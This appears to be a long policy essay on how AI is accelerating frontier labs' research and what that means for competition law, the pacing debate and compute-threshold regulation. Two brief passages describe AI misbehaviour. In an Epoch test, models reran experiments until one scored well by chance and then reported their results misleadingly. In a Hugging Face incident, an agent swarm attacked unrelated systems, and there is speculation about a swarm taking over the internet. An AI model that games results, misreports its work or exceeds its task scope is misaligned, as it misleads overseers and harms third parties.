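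OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If the alternative was having no agents at all, six people with agents do about as much as ten without, so agents make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. That is a large benefit, but far below some of the speedups that lab staff report when asked directly.

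Anthropic uses a different measure. By its own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, so the 26% figure warrants caution, but the rise is too steep for generous grading alone to explain.

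### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measures of activity can't show whether models improve faster as a result. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from August to October to try to answer that question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment.

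They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current speed-up.

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The 80% is also a judgement, because there was no Anthropic without AI assistance to compare against.

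Outsiders can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, some of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that a rival could use immediately, and secrecy is preserving that advantage.

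Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record understates the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) On released models alone, one can describe Anthropic's progress as a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Adding the unreleased models makes a general acceleration hard to deny. A follower that compares itself only with released products may therefore think it is keeping up when it isn't.

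Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster methods must improve for capability growth to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability growth comes from training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

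Finding better methods in turn takes labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, researchers need four to nine times as much effective labour to discover methods two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. The tenfold figure is uncertain and OpenAI's survey answer seems to be much lower, so the agreement between Cotra's estimate and Anthropic's report is less impressive than it looks.

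The same formula can be used to compare the effects of late access to the best models and a shortage of compute. Suppose the models on sale multiply a follower's research labour by five, while the leader's unreleased model multiplies its own by ten. With equal staff and compute, the follower discovers methods 71% as fast as the leader. If it had the leader's model but only a tenth of the compute for experiments, it would discover them 32% as fast. Late access would then hurt much less than a shortage of chips, which is encouraging for Microsoft or Amazon but discouraging for Moonshot. But the result assumes that labour and compute matter equally. Access to the model would matter more if agents could design experiments that need much less compute.

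### Reasons to expect a smaller or shorter advantage

A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI cannot yet fully automate AI R&D (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method of training after pretraining. The test compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

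Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal running time, it achieved only 15%, and it seems to have copied earlier work. Fable 5 failed to produce a useful improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both wrote up their results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

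This was a test of one invention, and the labs now use stronger models and far more computing power. The result is also compatible with METR's finding, because METR measured the progress of a company where experienced people choose the problems and discard bad results, while Owen and Bye removed the people. OpenAI's researchers describe the same division of labour. In interviews, they credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and complained about the agents' research judgement, though they also said that Codex helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

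As long as this lasts, some of the advantage depends on people who can leave. A company also needs good researchers to detect misleading results, so a follower that rents the same agents but lacks such researchers will get less out of the agents.

Followers seem to be accelerating too. On the Progress Index, Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the leaders in both July and December, and AISI found a similarly steady lag in cybersecurity. A follower that stays the same number of months behind an accelerating leader must also be accelerating, after a delay. Besides copying and distillation, it can use the leader's agents for its own research after each release.

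These lags are based only on released models, so they would miss any advantage a lab keeps private. They also cover only five months. The evidence is therefore consistent with a private lead that levels off at a few months or one that has only begun to grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, any effect on the gap between labs should start to appear in 2027 models.

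### Will better harnesses concentrate the industry further?

Gundlach and other MIT researchers give three reasons to expect harnesses to strengthen the leading labs. Later evidence supports some of these reasons more strongly than others.

The first reason is that harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones. The controlled comparisons don't support this as a general rule, because the strongest models often gained least. It is most plausible for the longest and hardest jobs, which weak models can't finish even with checks. Customers are also likely to pay the most for those jobs.

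The second reason is the rising cost of optimising harnesses, especially if they come to use elaborate combinations of models. Suppose a company tests 200 versions of a harness on 100 tasks each. At $1 a task, this costs $20,000, which a start-up can afford. If each task occupies a team of agents for hours and costs $200, the total is $4 million. Many start-ups could not afford that, but Microsoft easily could. Rising costs therefore favour firms with many customers, including platform companies, more than they favour labs in particular.

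Labs have one advantage here, because they pay only the running cost of their own models. A lab with a gross margin of 65% could do the $4 million of testing for about $1.4 million. But it isn't clear that such spending would help much, because a year of work on Claude Code added little to Opus 5's success in Liu and Han's test.

The remaining reason is that a lab can develop its model and harness together. Gundlach and colleagues worry that outside harnesses could get worse with each new Claude. They compare this to Apple's ability to favour its own apps in the App Store, and note that SWE-agent, an outside harness, already lowers some models' scores.

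A direct test would train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, each in a different harness, and then run both copies in both harnesses. Suppose each copy solves 70% of tasks in its own harness and 64% in the other. Training in the harness would add six points that an outsider with a rented model couldn't get. If each copy solves 70% in either harness, the skills learned in training carry over, and outsiders benefit as soon as they can rent the model.

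The comparisons of finished products look more like the second case, since neither METR nor Liu and Han found that a lab's own harness clearly beat good outside ones. These results don't rule out a benefit from training inside a harness, because they don't show how the same models would have performed without that training. Labs also have a reason to train for many harnesses, since much of their revenue comes from customers who use their own harnesses.

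Cursor provides the closest thing to direct evidence that joint training works. Composer 2 learned to write summaries inside Cursor's harness, and these led to fewer errors than summaries produced by prompting. A company that only rents a model can't train it to do this.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of Claude Code, so competitors could study the harness it combines with its models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a leaked harness is worth a lot if it improves any model, but little if it works well with only one. The similar scores of different harnesses suggest that, in programming at least, most of what Claude Code does was already available elsewhere.

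Gundlach and colleagues also thought that training a model from scratch for a private harness would cost outsiders too much. Cursor avoided that cost by starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft avoided a frontier-scale run by training a small specialist model for MDASH. Companies outside the frontier labs can therefore do joint training, but they need either the money to train a model or a good open-weight model to start from. A company that only rents access to a model has neither the weights nor permission to change them.

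## What the evidence means for competition policy and regulation

Companies that build systems on rented models may want the law to guarantee their access to those models. Competition law offers several remedies, each suited to a different kind of market power. In AI, that power could come from control of computing capacity, models, or the platforms where people already work, or from the difficulty of switching suppliers.

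| Possible source of power | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Labs rent capacity from cloud companies that own shares in them | Amazon and Microsoft have plenty of chips and still trailed the frontier | Merger control |
| Models | Gross margins of about 65% | Two labs are roughly level and several others are months behind | Fair access to models |
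| Platforms | 65% of large companies prefer an existing supplier | Developers thought much less of Copilot after trying Cursor | Limits on favouring one's own applications |
| Cost of leaving | Testing a replacement model takes increasing effort | Most large companies already use several models | Rights to move data and records |

### Matching the remedy to the problem

Merger control fits best where companies that should compete own parts of each other. Siegler (2026) points out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Microsoft and Amazon are each big investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a platform company owns a quarter of a lab, every dollar of profit it takes from the lab costs it 25 cents as a shareholder, so it still gains by competing, but less than an independent rival would.

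SpaceX's purchase of Cursor raises a different concern. SpaceX develops its own models, so it might profit by making rival models work badly in a harness that programmers liked for its neutrality. The controlled comparisons suggest that programmers could then switch to another competent harness without losing much accuracy, so the harm would probably be small.

A duty to give outsiders fair access to models would be harder to enforce. A lab could technically comply while charging a price nobody would pay, so the regulator would soon be setting prices. In the earlier example of an office assistant, the best model was worth $10 more per user than the open-weight alternative, or $40 if the lab pulled further ahead. The regulator would have to decide how much of that extra value the lab may keep, when the lab needs some of it to pay for training.

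The case for such a duty is weak while a builder can move from one lab to another and lose only a few weeks of progress. It would get stronger if one lab automated its AI research and its private lead kept growing. Even then, safety restrictions would conflict with the duty. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, it kept a dangerous tool from attackers but also denied some of its competitors an excellent model. A modest rule could require a lab to publish its criteria for early access and apply them equally to companies that compete with its products.

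### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies gained equity or revenue-sharing rights and some say in the labs' decisions, and the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could restrict other developers' access to chips and talent and make it expensive for the labs to change cloud providers.

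After an inquiry of about 15 months, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as a merger. Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA found that it had not taken control. Labs broke the ECI record thirteen times in the 21 months to June 2026. At that rate, they would have broken it about nine times during the inquiry.

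Authorities have gone further against companies that control distribution. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app, but refused to make it sell Chrome. In October, the CMA gave Google a special regulatory status in search that covers its AI-written summaries but not the Gemini assistant.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's WhatsApp terms, which shut out rival AI assistants, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order temporary measures. In January 2026 it also began to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. The Commission has been examining since November 2025 whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services need stricter rules. A CMA inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider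 the same.

These priorities fit the evidence fairly well, because a lab's lead can disappear before an investigation ends, while Google's and Meta's control over distribution has lasted many years. None of these measures requires a lab to supply its best model to competitors.

### The dispute over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two safety reasons for slowing the development of frontier models. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is that, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports the first reason.

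Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with China. He promises developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassures companies that might otherwise refuse, but it also means that the leaders would keep their positions under his proposal.

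Critics have focused on the second reading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. Siegler lists other motives cynics suspect, including runaway spending and a shortage of compute, but also takes seriously the possibility that the labs are simply frightened by what they see.

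Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that a slowdown would also suit the labs. Models have improved so quickly that other things have fallen behind, and a slowdown would give the labs time to profit from what they already have. Thompson earlier argued that agents need a close fit between model and harness, which would direct profits to Anthropic and OpenAI, but has wavered since building a harness and hearing Nadella describe one that runs models from many developers. If outsiders can build good harnesses, the labs have more reason to want time to turn their models into products that customers won't leave.

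According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went further and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. In what amounts to a reply, Amodei writes in the November essay that being ahead helps Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices, but he concedes that it also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and some of its lead for safety.

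### Who gains from a slower frontier?

The earlier payback example shows why labs might want to slow down together. In that example, a training run costs $2 billion, the best model earns an extra $300 million a month, and a follower needs four months to match it.

| New model every | Training cost per year | Extra income per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $12.0 billion | $3.6 billion | −$8.4 billion |
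| 4 months | $6.0 billion | $3.6 billion | −$2.4 billion |
| 6 months | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 12 months | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |

Releasing a new model every four months instead of every two saves the lab $6 billion without reducing its extra income, because it still replaces each model just as the follower catches up. Slowing further saves less and leaves months in which the lab has no lead to charge for. No lab can safely slow down alone, since a rival at the same level would release a better model and take the extra income. These numbers are invented and leave out the labs' ordinary revenue, and real training runs may cost much less, but Thompson's argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

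The months without a lead benefit companies that rely on open-weight models. Chinese developers wouldn't be bound by an American limit, although US restrictions on rented chips could still slow them. If the frontier slowed to 7 ECI points a year, a follower 5 points behind that kept improving by 14 points a year would catch up in under nine months. The follower would probably slow down too, because followers get much of their progress from copying and distilling the leaders' models.

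If frontier models improved more slowly, it is unclear whether the systems built on existing models would keep improving. Newer releases of Claude Code and Qwen Code did not clearly outperform older ones using the same model. Specialised security systems, however, kept improving on CyberGym while the labs' own entries barely did. A platform company with a narrow task and a good way to check results could therefore gain a lot from slower frontier progress, while a company selling a general coding assistant might gain little. Customers would get today's capability at falling prices but wait longer for anything better.

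The effect of such a rule depends on whether it delays a lab's internal use of a new model or the model's public release. Amodei's November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the previous section's example, a lab that had a new model to itself for three months and used it to double the speed of its research gained three months on its rival. A 60-day wait would cut that gain to about one month, and a 90-day wait would remove it, provided the lab still released the model on time. Such a rule would hurt the leader most. A rule that delays public release but allows internal use would favor the leader, and Sacks's charge would fit it much better.

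### The antitrust suit and the waiver

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

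US law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply. The subscribers have to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough without facts that suggest they agreed. Companies are free to ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Public essays calling for regulation therefore look like weak evidence for the suit.

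A private agreement on the pace of development would be much riskier for the labs. In 1978, a professional society that had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it rested on competition itself being harmful. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

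Labs can share details of an incident or a dangerous behaviour without discussing when they will release their next models, so an antitrust waiver could cover safety information and exclude release plans. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem altogether and would also bind companies that had not agreed to anything.

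### Whom the rules cover

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily committing to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia, and reports that the government was considering giving the agreement legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

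Microsoft isn't among the six. Whether the Accord reaches a system indirectly depends on which models its builder rents.

| System | Did its builder sign? | Main outside model | Did that model's developer sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH | No (Microsoft) | GPT-5.4 | Yes (OpenAI) |
| AESIR | No (TrendAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes (Anthropic) |
| NSFOCUS's system | No | GLM-5.3 | No (Z.ai) |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | Yes (SpaceX, since August) | Kimi K2.5 | No (Moonshot) |

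An audit of OpenAI would cover the model that handles MDASH's hardest cases, but not the harness. The NSFOCUS system scored 11 points above Mythos 5 on CyberGym, and nobody involved in it has made a commitment under the Accord.

American legislation mostly starts from training compute when defining which developers it covers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's definition, as CounselStack reproduces it, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

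Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by early December. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations (July version) | Audits and transparency, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Government approval before release |
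| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier labs", in its sponsors' words | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on the growth of capabilities |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses nearly the same definition as California and sorts developers by size. The large tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, and the very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, measured over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk. One of the bill's sponsors said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

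Tiers like these reduce the advantage that regulation gives to big firms. An audit costing $20 million a year would add about 6% to the yearly AI spending of a company at the bottom of the large tier, but 0.6% for one at the bottom of the very large tier. Developers below the large tier would not need the audit.

Under the July text, however, Microsoft's budget matters only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. If it hasn't, building MDASH creates no duties. The bill also limits "catastrophic risk" to harm in which a frontier model plays a material part, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A system made entirely of smaller models could cause the same damage and fall outside the definition.

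The SAFE AI Act would act on the labs more directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development, in effect banning fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, an open-weight model would match today's best closed model about a year before then.

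The administration also has its own system for checking models before release. Its most forceful use of the system was in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. It has not published the rules, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the system covers among the things outsiders don't know.

### Why a compute threshold misses its target

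Compute thresholds can miss models from the leading labs, since most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fall below 10²⁶ operations. The thresholds also give odd results when applied to rough compute estimates for other models.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Composer 2.5 | about 3.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
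| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | probably below 10²⁵ | No | No |

The figure for Composer 2.5 assumes that Kimi K2.5's training accounts for the 15% of compute that Cursor didn't supply itself. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash uses 5 billion parameters per token, so by the 6ND rule it would need about 330 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is eleven times as many tokens as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1.

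On these estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ covers Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher on the ECI. OpenAI could still count as a frontier developer because of another, larger model. But the FRONTIER Act requires a public report when a developer releases a new *frontier* model, so a developer might not have to publish one for a better model trained with less compute.

Lowering the threshold brings in companies that nobody regards as frontier labs. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October sets it at 10²⁵, which costs about $14 million to reach under the earlier assumptions about chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He seems to have a point, since Cursor was still an independent start-up when it released Composer 2.5. But Sacks is also a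 venture capitalist with an interest in keeping start-ups unregulated.

Supporters of strict regulation disliked the draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Both criticisms can be true of a bill that covers many companies but asks little of the largest.

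### Does the best model still set the limit?

The usual argument for regulating a few labs is that most powerful systems depend on a powerful model. The evidence for this is strongest for long tasks where errors accumulate, because a weaker model rarely finishes the longest ones even when each step is checked well. Mythos Preview's advantage was also clearest in simulated attacks with many dependent steps. Adding more models to a weak system often helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

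The same argument is weaker for finding security flaws. An attacker may need only one flaw, and a scanner running on OpenAI's smallest model found real bugs in FreeBSD for less than $100. Testing one model by itself also doesn't reveal everything that many copies might do together, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

Regulating every system builder instead would be unworkable, because anyone with a subscription can write a harness, and IronCurtain's is free to download. It would be more practical to choose which models to cover based on what they can do, and to test each one in a strong harness with many attempts. Repeated attempts with a good checker can greatly raise a model's success rate, so a single-attempt test could badly underestimate the model. Regulators would also need to repeat the test when better harnesses appear, because a model that was safe to release in June might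 be part of a much more capable system by December.

Open-weight models limit how long withholding a dangerous closed model can protect anyone. In AISI's latest comparison, they were about five months behind closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, withholding a closed model gives defenders about five months to find and repair the flaws it could exploit.
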